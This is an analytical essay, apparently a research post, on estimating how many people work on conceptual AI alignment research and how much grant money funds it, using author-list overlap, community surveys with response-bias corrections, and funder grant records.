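However, the second list includes seven people who probably don't belong to the field. They wrote papers on cryptographic defences and backdoors in machine learning, or on how neural networks represent the world, and none of them is on the first list. Leaving them out lowers the estimate by 14, to 73, with an interval of about 55 to 91. Whether to include them depends on how one treats academics in neighbouring subjects.

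Both figures may be too low because Arb compiled both lists and probably noticed some of the people it named through their papers, which increases the overlap. As a count of regular contributors, the figures could be too high if some authors wrote only one relevant post that year and otherwise worked on something else. The estimate also covers theorists of every kind, including employees of the Alignment Research Center and UK AISI.

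Adding back the eight people named under high-actuation spaces brings the count to 81 to 95 people. Dovetail's 2024 entry listed five names and 2 FTEs, or 0.4 FTE per person. At that rate, 81 to 95 people would equal about 32 to 38 FTEs, which is within the 29 to 50 from the simulation of Arb's agenda estimates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both calculations depend on what Arb chose to include, and the rate comes from a single group.

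A second list compiled by somebody else would be better. Rice's database, AI Watch, is a separate source, but it was last updated in June 2024. People who have joined or left the field since then would reduce the overlap between the lists and make the field look larger. Paul Christiano, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell head the database's list of people with posts at several organisations, and that kind of skew towards famous people makes the method unreliable. Personal grants awarded in 2025 would be a more useful comparison, once the estimator had removed the experimental projects.

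### Academics who do not call it alignment

The seven authors dropped from the trial are a small example of a larger problem, which is that game theorists, logicians, philosophers and learning theorists work on questions that matter to alignment, often without mentioning it. Neither the 2023 Shallow Review nor McAleese sought them out. An academic commenting on McAleese's 2025 post said that some researchers focus more or less entirely on AI safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at "Responsible AI" programmes in American universities. McAleese replied that he might add an "other" category.

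*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* makes the best-known case for including these researchers. It models the work of academics in adjacent areas and argues that their contribution is at least of the same order of magnitude as that of effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the early funding for AI safety. The essay expresses high confidence that the academic contribution is notable but low confidence in its specific estimates, many of which are rough guesses multiplied together. It also describes the upward trend in academic work as more important than the level.

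Including academics is consistent with a definition based on content. Arb lists *Off-switching not guaranteed*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, under agent foundations. The paper belongs there because of its subject, whether or not Neth knows of the Alignment Forum. Leaving out similar work because its author uses another discipline's vocabulary would bring back the test of motives that Ngo rejected. It would also mislead funders, who might pay for a result that a mathematics department has already produced.

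The argument against including them is mainly practical, because no one has a good way to estimate how much of their time is relevant. As an invented example, if 5,000 academics worked in the relevant parts of game theory, logic, philosophy and learning theory, and 1% of their time had some bearing on alignment, they would add 50 FTEs. At 0.2% they would add 10, and at 3% they would add 150. Even the lowest figure exceeds the 8 FTEs in agent foundations organisations. Allowing for relevant academic work also widened the range in the 80,000 Hours estimates for 2022. The version that did so had a 90% interval of 125 to 1,848 technical FTEs, a 15-fold range. The version based on McAleese's table had a fivefold range, from 110 to 552.

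One can also reasonably doubt that the hours are equivalent. A theorem in game theory may help with alignment only after someone has worked out how it applies to AI systems, and its author may have no interest in doing so. If the count is meant to show how many people could continue the agent foundations tradition, it should exclude most of these academics.

It is best to divide university researchers into two groups. The main total should include those whose papers address a problem that the alignment literature recognises, whatever they call their subject. Those who only produce mathematics or philosophy that alignment researchers might use should go on a separate line, with a wide range. Any total that combines the two groups should be labelled as such.

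Sampling can make the first group manageable. The estimator starts with papers already on the list, collects the academic papers that cite them or that they cite, and classifies a random sample. If this produces 400 candidates and six of a sample of 50 pass the test, the estimate is 12%, or about 48 papers. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, at about 22 to 95 papers, but reading a sample is better than guessing what share of a whole discipline is relevant. The estimator then converts the authors' time to FTEs, as for everyone else, and most professors will count as a small fraction of one.

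Academics can also inflate estimates of growth by changing their vocabulary. A professor who has studied the same problem since 2015 may first use the word "alignment" in 2025, perhaps because a funder has started to offer money for it. A search for the word would count the professor as a new researcher. An estimator can avoid this by checking each apparently new academic's earlier papers and also counting the academic in any year they were already working on the problem.

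## What surveys of the community can add

Staff pages and author lists name researchers but seldom show how many hours they spend on conceptual work. Surveys can collect this information directly from researchers, including those whom no organisation lists. But no published survey seems to report what share of alignment researchers do conceptual work. Most collect opinions about different approaches, which can't be converted into a headcount.

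### AE Studio's survey of 2024

AE Studio ran the most relevant survey in early 2024, through an open link on LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the Alignment Forum. In its call for responses, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio offered to give $40 to an AI safety charity for each researcher who completed the form. When a reader asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher, AE Studio replied that it would encourage "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part.

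*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports how about 125 respondents rated groups of approaches, adapted from the 2023 Shallow Review, on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". Interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can do, were rated highest. Next came work on controlling models, such as fine-tuning them or removing deception, then plans to have AI do the alignment research, and finally theory.

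The write-up gives this order but no percentage for theory. It ranks approaches by converting each rating into points, from −2 to +2, and adding them up. A total of 40 points could come from 20 people who found theory very promising or 40 who found it somewhat promising, with everyone else neutral. Readers can calculate the actual shares from the anonymised answers and code in the *Alignment survey dashboard*.

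Even an exact share would measure only enthusiasm. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. They also warn against concluding that people should stop doing theory. The warning is sound, although they have an interest in it because they expect the neglected approaches their company favours to count mostly as theory.

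In a comment on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, MATS reported a similar order of preference among its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors. So the ranking doesn't seem specific to AE Studio's respondents, though the two groups may well overlap.

### What people do, favour and find neglected

Recent surveys have asked far more often which approaches people find promising or neglected than what people work on themselves. Those opinions don't measure how many people do conceptual research, since someone who runs experiments all year may think theory is both the most promising approach and the most neglected.

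In the 2025 *Expert Survey* of research priorities, 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security research. The highly rated areas centred on early warning and monitoring of AI risks. These ratings reflect promise rather than current effort, so an area can score well on both measures without anyone working on it.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk in 2026. The organisers asked which sub-fields most needed a large increase in resources, and respondents could pick up to three. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options, and the list did not separate theory from experiments. Because the question was about neglect, the result is weak evidence of how many attendees did technical research. If anything, a field that already has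 plenty of people should get fewer votes.

The same organisers also asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin". One commenter pointed out that some people might think this meant what to expand, and others how to divide a fixed budget. A respondent who thought every cause deserved more support wrote that their answers mainly reflected which causes seemed most neglected.

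*Community polls on alignment controversies II* has a similar problem. The research group CaML put the poll questions to 15 alignment researchers and then to forum readers. One item asks whether research into how language models learn, such as singular learning theory, is "underrated" relative to work on instilling specific behaviours. Agreement could rise while the number of theorists also rose, if people came to think that the field needed even more of them. One reader did make a claim about headcount, commenting that agent foundations was neglected and that "barely anyone is trying", but gave no figure. Another declined to answer the polls because his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms.

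Broader surveys are even less useful here. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* compares whole causes, such as animal welfare and global health. LessWrong's reader surveys ask for a profession but list AI as a single option. *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing AI risk* is a recruitment tool, so people who aren't looking for a job or a cofounder have little reason to fill it in. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts about strategy, which deliberately avoided technical detail.

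*Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, which reports 22 responses from 2022, comes closest to asking about people's own work. Its organisers wanted to build software for alignment researchers, so they asked how people spent their time, and several gave percentages. One spent 50% of their time programming experiments, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas, while another spent 60% thinking alone.

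The group as a whole spent most of its time reading, discussing, writing and brainstorming. Not all of that time should be counted as conceptual research, since experimenters also read papers and talk to colleagues. Classifying it correctly would require knowing what output these activities were for, which the survey did not ask. The survey does show that researchers are willing to report how they divide their time.

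### Turning a share into a number

Suppose a survey did ask the right question, and 10 of 100 respondents said that they did conceptual work. Applied to the 604 FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a share of 10% gives about 60 FTEs. A different 100 people would probably have given a slightly different answer, and a standard way to allow for that is the Wilson interval. With $\hat p$ for the observed share, $n$ for the number of respondents and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

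$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 10 out of 100, this comes to about 5.5% to 17.4%, or 33 to 105 FTEs, a threefold range. For 40 out of 400, the range is 45 to 81 FTEs, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many answers.

The calculation also treats a share of people as a share of working time. If the ten conceptual researchers average 0.4 FTE each and the other 90 average 0.9, the conceptual share of the hours is

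$$\frac{10\times 0.4}{10\times 0.4+90\times 0.9}\approx 4.7\%$$

which gives 28 FTEs instead of 60. Multiplying the survey's share by McAleese's total also mixes two definitions of the field, since an open survey reaches the independent researchers missing from his table.

### Who answers an open survey

The Wilson interval assumes that every researcher was equally likely to respond. Nobody has a complete list of alignment researchers to sample from, and AE Studio did not try to draw a random sample. The write-up doesn't estimate how many alignment researchers there were or what percentage the survey reached, though a commenter asked about both.

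The donations give some idea of who took part. Berg and colleagues report donations of $3,720, or $40 for each of 93 people. Of these, 37 chose AI Safety Camp and 26 chose MATS, so about two thirds of the money went to two training programmes. People can support a programme without having attended it, but these choices are consistent with the rest of the survey data, in which most respondents were under 30 and about 60% had been involved in alignment for less than two years.

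One person who abandoned AE Studio's survey partway through found it long and guessed that it would mainly attract junior people who valued their time less. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding and about 75% had done the work for more than a year. This is good evidence that the respondents were really researchers, but it doesn't show that the survey got the proportions of different kinds of researchers right, because a sample of only funded researchers can still contain too many or too few theorists.

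Surveys may overrepresent theorists. About half of the respondents in the 2022 workflow survey shared their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. Theorists rely on such sites more than experimenters do if conferences seldom accept their papers, and a survey link posted there will reach them easily. Staff at AI companies may also answer less often, because they are busy or worry about confidentiality. On the other hand, the employers that AE Studio's respondents named include Conitzer's laboratory and the causal incentives group but not MIRI or the Alignment Research Center, though people from those two organisations may have answered without naming their employer.

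A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If theorists are $r$ times as likely to answer as other researchers, and the survey finds a share $q$, then the true share is

$$p=\frac{q}{q+r(1-q)}$$

The table applies this to the same 10 out of 100, again multiplied by 604.

| Theorists' chance of answering, compared with others | Estimated FTEs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 110 | 63–179 |
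| Equally likely | 60 | 33–105 |
| Twice as likely | 32 | 17–58 |

If nobody knows which row is right, the estimate ranges from 17 to 179. A larger sample would not help much, because even with unlimited responses the estimate could be anywhere from 32 to 110. A twofold difference in response rates is not extreme for a survey that spreads through forum posts and group chats.

### A survey that would settle more

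The most important improvement is to compile an invitation list from staff pages, grant records and author lists, and to publish it with the number of replies. Individual answers can stay private. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) shows how a known invitation list lets a survey report its response rate. The survey went to alumni of the first four MATS programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% described their current work as alignment or control research, including independent alignment research.

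Those percentages imply about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said that they did such work. The true share is therefore between 36%, if none of the non-respondents did such work, and 90%, if all of them did. This range is wide, but it requires no assumptions about who chose to answer. A survey shared through an open link can't provide such a range, because nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it.

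Conceptual researchers are so few that most invitations in a simple random sample would go to people who run experiments. It makes more sense to invite every known conceptual researcher, plus a random sample of everyone else to find conceptual work that existing lists have missed. If all the known conceptual researchers reply, the results for that group have no sampling error.

The form should be short. AE Studio's included personality and moral-values questionnaires, and although the call estimated 10 to 15 minutes, one reader took 30. A count needs only a few questions:

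- How many hours did you work in a typical week in each quarter of the past year?
- What percentage of those hours went into research mainly intended to produce definitions, arguments, proofs or formal models for AI alignment? What percentage went into alignment experiments, and into everything else?
- Who employed you or paid for the work, and when does the present funding end?
- If the number of alignment researchers stayed the same, should more or fewer of them do conceptual work?

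Asking by quarter helps because percentages can vary from month to month. One respondent in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* warned that theirs probably varied wildly. The last question measures neglect, and its wording prevents respondents from answering that everything should grow. It should come after the questions about hours, so that nobody mistakes it for a question about their own work.

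The employer question makes it possible to correct for groups that answer less often. If group $g$ has $N_g$ people and its respondents average $\bar y_g$ FTEs of conceptual work each, the corrected total is

$$\hat C=\sum_g N_g\,\bar y_g$$

The figures below are invented.

| Group | People | Replies | Conceptual FTE per respondent | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 200 | 20 | 0.05 | 10 |
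| Nonprofits and government | 250 | 50 | 0.10 | 25 |
| Universities | 100 | 30 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Independents | 50 | 25 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Total | 600 | 125 | | 75 |

Without the correction, the 125 respondents' average of 0.176 FTE would give 106 FTE for 600 people. This differs from the corrected figure because half of the independents replied but only a tenth of the company staff did. The corrected figure has a weakness too, because it scales up the 1 FTE of conceptual work done by the 20 company respondents, possibly all by one person, to 10 FTE. Reweighting also cannot represent an organisation from which nobody replied.

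In an older survey on existential risk from AI, uneven response between MIRI staff and everyone else had little effect on the average answer to the first question. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* reports that 17 of the roughly 117 people who received the survey, or 15%, worked at MIRI. Among the 27 respondents who named an employer, five, or 19%, worked there, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the first question, MIRI staff gave an average probability of 70% and the others about 19%. Weighting MIRI staff at 15% instead of 19% would lower the combined average from about 28% to 26%.

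This kind of correction still assumes that people who reply resemble colleagues who don't. A researcher commenting on *2022 AI expert survey results* suggested collecting some characteristics of non-respondents, then checking whether these differ from the respondents' characteristics and whether they correlate with the answers. For alignment, the estimator could look up whether each invited person had posted on the Alignment Forum or published a theory paper that year. The estimator could also pick 20 non-respondents at random and follow up with each one, asking only the question about percentages.

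To measure change, the survey has to go out every year with the same wording, preferably to the same people as well as newcomers. If 10 of 100 respondents did conceptual work one year and 15 of a different 100 did the next, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 14. Two surveys of that size could therefore miss a 50% increase in the share doing conceptual work. Asking the same people again removes much of this sampling noise and shows whether a theorist missing from the later count has left the field, moved to experiments or stopped answering.

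## Estimating the grant money

Grant records have an advantage over staff pages and surveys because funders usually publish who received a grant, when, and how much. But the records cover payments rather than research, so turning them into yearly spending on conceptual work takes several steps. The estimator collects each funder's grants, classifies them by the chosen definition, and removes regrants, which are funds that one funder gives to another to grant again. The estimator then spreads multi-year awards over the years they cover, adjusts for inflation, and finally adds budgets that never appear as grants, such as the salaries of theorists at AI companies.

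### Totals for the whole field

Spending totals are easier to find for AI safety as a whole than for conceptual research. McAleese collected several in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the field's spending at about $9 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for 2020, between $10 million and $50 million, is too wide to show whether spending rose or fell from 2019.

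McAleese's own figures for 2024 come mostly from funders' grant databases.

| Source | 2024, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
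| Other | 1.0 |
| Total | 111.2 |

He counted only the part of each funder's giving that went to AI safety, so his total doesn't include all of the $19.86 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that year. It also leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams.

The total grew about twelvefold between 2017 and 2024. US consumer prices rose by about 28% over those years, so the 2017 figure is worth about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars, and the real increase is closer to tenfold. The tenfold figure is also doubtful, because different people made the two estimates using different lists of funders.

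The figures for 2025 are much larger. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, made about $400 million in public grants that year from its two funds most relevant to AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. With smaller funders included, the total is around $550 million. Plans and projections for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

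Part of the fivefold increase from 2024 to 2025 comes from a change in what is counted. The $400 million includes everything in two broad funds, whereas McAleese counted only the grants he considered AI safety. His table also had no row for Longview. The 2026 figures are even less reliable, because Longview's projection is simply double what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

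None of these totals separates out conceptual research. One per cent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants is $4 million, and all conceptual research may not cost much more than that in a year. Misclassifying a small share of one large funder's grants could therefore change the estimate by more than the total found from all other funders.

### Classifying the grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* is a useful example of how to sort a grant database and how much the result depends on the filter. Its author downloaded Open Philanthropy's list of grants partway through 2024, kept those filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed the policy grants, and sorted the rest into groups, including one for theory. The work took a few hours and relied mostly on the grants' names, and the author warns that there are errors.

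Technical safety had received $28 million in 2024 by then, and 68% of it went to evaluations and benchmarks. All the other technical approaches, including theory, shared about $9 million, so theory received at most that much in that sample. Excluding evaluations, technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, 83% below 2022.

Filtering by the AI label probably made the drop look steeper. In May 2024 the funder awarded $2,381,609 to MATS, but Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* page lists the grant under capacity building, not AI. The filter would therefore miss a sum equal to more than a fifth of the projected 2024 figure. The analysis included other field-building grants, so this one belonged in it too.

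A fall in grants also doesn't necessarily mean there was less research to fund. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that its technical safety grantmaking had been too limited by its own capacity, which depended partly on hiring technical grantmakers. He added that when the team looked into what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. That finding gives some support to the view that good projects were scarce, although he was describing technical safety generally, not conceptual alignment in particular.

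The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of its recommended grants by recipient, which makes conceptual work easier to pick out, but a recipient's name doesn't always show what the money was for. In 2023 the fund recommended $3,247,000 for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, not its theorists. Searching by the organisation's name would therefore add over $3 million of empirical work to the theory total. The text of McAleese's overview gives the same grant as $325,000, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, so secondary figures are worth checking against the funder's own list.

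The table below sorts grants from the fund's main rounds by the earlier definitions. In 2023, "mainly theoretical" covers Orthogonal. In 2024 it covers the Alignment Research Center and a research programme led by Sam Eisenstat. In 2025 it covers Eisenstat, John Wentworth, David Lorell, James Payor, CORAL and AFFINE, a network for agent foundations. In 2026 it covers Eisenstat, Payor, AFFINE and Dovetail. The wider groups are PIBBSS, ACS, the Meaning Alignment Institute, Softmax, Timaeus and Simplex.

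| Round | Mainly theoretical | Wider groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $55,000 | $699,000 | $754,000 |
| 2024 | $300,000 | $626,000 | $926,000 |
| 2025 | $1,667,000 | $639,000 | $2,306,000 |
| 2026 | $1,929,000 | $2,841,000 | $4,770,000 |

The table leaves out a second, specially marked sum that some recipients have. These sums total about $1.5 million in 2025 and $1.0 million in 2026, all for the wider groups.

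The large increase depends on the starting year and on which organizations are counted. In 2022 the fund recommended $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center as general support, without dividing it between theory and evaluations. If all of it is counted as theory, the total for mainly theoretical work is higher in 2022 than in either 2025 or 2026. Whether to include the Center on Long-Term Risk matters almost as much. It received $1,327,000 in 2023 and $200,000 in 2025, so including it reduces the rise in the total between those years from threefold to about 20%.

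All the money in the table came from Jaan Tallinn until 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, contributed too. If the list gives the sums in the same order as the donors' names, as it seems to, Moskovitz supplied $1,799,000 of the $1,929,000 for mainly theoretical work in 2026, and Tallinn's contribution to that work fell from $1,667,000 to $130,000. The fund's total for theoretical work rose even though Tallinn gave less, so it is not a reliable measure of his interest in theory.

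### Regrants and dates

A dollar can pass through several funders before it reaches a researcher. Open Philanthropy's main funder is the foundation Good Ventures (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*), and Open Philanthropy has in turn given money to the Long-Term Future Fund. Adding up what all three gave would triple-count any dollar that passed through all of them.

To avoid counting the same money twice, McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which came to $3.1 million in 2023, before adding the two funders' totals together. McAleese mentions no adjustment for a smaller overlap, the $692,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the Long-Term Future Fund in the same year. Other grants could also be counted twice. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation set aside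 for AI safety in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which grants the money again.

Some payments between funders cover the recipient's own costs and aren't regranted. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* page also lists $15,961,273 for Longview's operating costs in October 2024. That money won't reappear in anyone's research grant, but it still doesn't belong in an estimate of research spending.

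The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count money only when it reaches the people doing the research. This requires complete grant lists from the last funder in the chain, which don't always exist. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. An estimate based on public entries would omit about 12% of the money. It might omit a larger share of the money for conceptual research if independent researchers are more likely to ask for privacy.

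That report also covers 16 months, so the $12.16 million paid works out to about $9.1 million a year, which is the figure to compare with other years. The fund recommended $13.0 million over the same period, so using recommendations instead of payments would overstate the spending by 7%.

Once regrants are out of the list, one formula covers classification, timing and inflation. For year $y$, the conceptual spending is

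$$S_y=\frac{P_b}{P_y}\sum_j c_j A_j\frac{m_{jy}}{D_j}$$

Here $A_j$ is the size of grant $j$, $c_j$ is the fraction that pays for conceptual work, $D_j$ is the number of months the grant covers, and $m_{jy}$ is how many of those months fall in year $y$. The price index $P$ converts the result into base year $b$ prices. For example, suppose a $300,000 grant runs for two years from 1 July 2024 and half of it pays for theory. Before adjusting for inflation, it adds $37,500 to 2024, $75,000 to 2025 and $37,500 to 2026. Recording the theory half by award date would put all $150,000 in 2024.

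Real grants produce larger distortions. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) $11 million over five years, or $2.2 million a year. The 2023 Shallow Review listed the whole organisation's resources in 2021 as $12,222,246, which probably includes the entire award. If so, counting only one year's share of the award would reduce the figure to about $3.4 million.

Many grant lists omit durations, but the Long-Term Future Fund usually includes them. Its *December 2021* (2021) report lists $50,000 for six months of general research by Wentworth, or $100,000 a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes most of its grants only as "general support". In 2026 it recommended $1,019,000 for Dovetail. At Wentworth's rate, that would pay for about ten researcher-years, or two years of the 5 FTEs that McAleese counted there. The money might pay for new staff, a fellowship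 programme or several years of the present team. Until Dovetail says which, an estimate should give the yearly figure for both a one-year and a three-year grant.

Recipients may also never receive an award in full. The FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, had awarded $1.5 million that year to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. McAleese included the fund's grants only up to August 2022, because recipients had to return many later payments. He warned that his total of about $32 million could be too high if many grants were never fulfilled. Levine's grant is small relative to funding for the whole field, but it could be the largest item of the year in an estimate of conceptual funding.

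### Five small entries and a very large one

In the 2023 review, Gavin recorded the resources and staff behind many research agendas, so we can roughly calculate the cost per researcher. Five small entries under Theory have both a dollar figure and an FTE estimate.

| Agenda | Resources | FTEs | Per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) | $438,000 or more | 3 | $146,000 |
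| Hierarchical agency | $425,000 | 4 | $106,000 |
| "Sharp left turn" (a grant to Hebbar) | $269,200 | 2 | $135,000 |
| Disempowerment | $60,300 | 2 | $30,000 |
| Performative prediction | $33,200 | 1 | $33,000 |
| Total | $1,225,700 | 12 | $102,000 |

The average of roughly $100,000 matches Wentworth's grant, which is encouraging, but the largest entry is five times the smallest. The two smallest entries probably describe grants for part of a year, since two people can't run a project for long on $30,000 each without other income.

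The $425,000 figure for hierarchical agency seems to be the previous year's grant to all of ACS, since it is exactly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the group in the first half of 2022. Gavin listed a second ACS agenda, on interactions between language models, with another 4 FTEs, about $300,000 and two of the same people. If the $425,000 covered two years, only $212,500 of it belongs to 2023, and the average for the five entries drops to about $84,000.

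The five entries also cover only 12 of the 45 to 49 FTEs under Theory that year. Most of the other entries listed their resources as a question mark or a phrase such as "small fraction of Deepmind". Multiplying $102,000 by all 45 to 49 FTEs gives about $4.6 million to $5.0 million, but this assumes that staff at DeepMind and Conjecture cost no more than researchers living on small grants.

The same list also includes Open Agency Architecture, the plan to check an AI's actions against a formal model of the world. Gavin put its resources at "very roughly £50,000,000", with about 5 FTEs. At $1.27 to the pound, this is about $63.5 million, or 52 times the other five entries combined.

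| | Five small entries | With Open Agency Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Total resources | $1.2 million | $64.7 million |
| FTEs | 12 | 17 |
| Resources per FTE | $102,000 | $3.8 million |

Without the sixth entry, there appear to be few theorists, each costing little. With it, theory appears to have received more than the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on all of AI safety in 2023, and to be among the most expensive kinds of research in the field. Spreading the £50 million over four years, as the formula requires, reduces the amount counted for 2023 to about $15.9 million. The average is still about $1 million per FTE, which can't be what a theorist costs.

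The two columns measure different things. The five small sums are grants that researchers had received. The £50 million was a rough figure for a whole programme, most of it unspent, and it would eventually pay many people besides the five Gavin counted. Building a detailed simulation of the world and the software to verify plans against it is also largely engineering rather than conceptual research.

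Comparing years by heading would be even more misleading. The 2024 reviewers moved Open Agency Architecture out of the Theory heading, so Theory would appear to have lost about 98% of the money in these six entries even if every researcher kept the same grant. Nobody can update the calculation from the 2025 edition because Arb Research stopped collating public funding figures.

### Programmes that may include theory

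The largest recent sums that might fund conceptual research come from programmes that also fund other work. Each programme's announced budget is much easier to find than the amount that went to conceptual research.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the British government's share of the funding for the Open Agency Architecture. It funds mathematics that clearly fits the definition of conceptual work, such as formal languages for describing what a system may do, but it also pays for software and demonstrations. ARIA's staff count is a poor guide to the programme's size, since McAleese's 2025 table lists only one FTE for the agency. An estimator needs a list of the funded teams and the fraction of each team's work that is conceptual. Some of those teams will already be in the count of people, which is fine as long as the estimator doesn't count the grants twice by adding ARIA's budget to the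 teams' own budgets.

UK AISI's Alignment Project is a more promising source of money for theorists, because OpenAI gave to it partly to support conceptual approaches. At $100,000 per researcher-year, OpenAI's $7.5 million would pay for 75 researcher-years if all of it went to theory. Some will go to other work, and university overheads will raise the cost of each year. But even a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, would be close to the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for mainly theoretical work in 2025. An estimator would therefore do better to classify the project's awards one by one than to track down another dozen small grants.

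The institute's other programmes are less relevant. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund that awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project, mainly for work on problems such as misuse and attacks on AI systems. It also lists 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related failures. Theorists can apply to the Challenge Fund, which is open to proposals outside its priority areas, but nothing in its description suggests that they receive much of its money. The institute pays monthly in arrears, once researchers report on agreed milestones, so the money arrives well after the award date.

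Coefficient Giving offered $40 million through a request for proposals in technical AI safety that covered mostly experimental topics and some theoretical ones. If theory received 2% of the money, that would be $800,000, or eight researcher-years at $100,000 each. If it received 10%, that would be $4 million, or 40 researcher-years. The smaller amount would hardly change an estimate for conceptual research, but the larger might double it. The estimator has to find the awards in the funder's database and read what each one is for, because you can't tell from a university's name whether its grant funds a proof or a benchmark.

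For all these programmes, the estimate should have separate columns for money announced, money awarded and money awarded to conceptual work. If the amount awarded to conceptual work is unknown, that column should stay blank, with a range beside it. Using the announced budget instead is how £50 million and $33,200 ended up in the same list.

### Organisations' budgets and the cost of a researcher

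Grant lists omit conceptual research that companies, governments or private donors pay for directly. To estimate company spending, McAleese multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then by about two to cover payroll taxes, benefits, offices and computing. This gave a total of $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He assumed teams of 5 to 20 people at DeepMind and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. His 2025 staff numbers are 30 at DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, and the same costs per person give $45 million a year for those three companies.

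The cost of a researcher-year varies a good deal with the employer.

| Researcher | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, independent | $100,000 | Six-month grant |
| Five small theory entries | $102,000 | Resources divided by FTEs |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $286,000 | A year's income divided by 15 FTEs |
| DeepMind safety staff | $400,000 | McAleese's estimate |
| OpenAI or Anthropic safety staff | $600,000 | McAleese's estimate |

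Two philosophers at Anthropic would therefore cost about as much as all five small entries combined. The causal foundations group, with 4 to 8 FTEs in 2023, would have cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million if everyone in it had been on DeepMind's payroll. Several were doctoral students, so the real cost was lower, but it may still have exceeded the five entries' total of $1.2 million. UK AISI also pays its debate theorists' salaries from its own budget, not through its grants.

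Private donations are harder to trace. The Long-Term Future Fund recommended Wentworth's $50,000 to a private funder instead of paying it directly, so it doesn't appear in the fund's own payments. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor in 2021 and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. MIRI could spend that money over many years, so the donations are a poor measure of how much research it did in 2021.

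Most charities in the United States file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, which gives their income, total expenses and wages. But a theory organisation's total expenses are not necessarily what it spends on theory. McAleese calculated from these returns that MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. Redwood runs experiments on AI models, and computing probably accounts for part of the difference.

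At those ratios, a researcher on $100,000 costs MIRI $160,000 and Redwood $330,000. Even the wage figures include pay for managers, fundraisers and administrators. The ratios also mean that theory's share of the money will be smaller than its share of the people. If 5% of a field's researchers were theorists who cost 1.6 times their salary, and the rest cost 3.3 times the same salary, theory would receive about 2.5% of the money. A low share of funding is therefore weak evidence that funders neglect theory.

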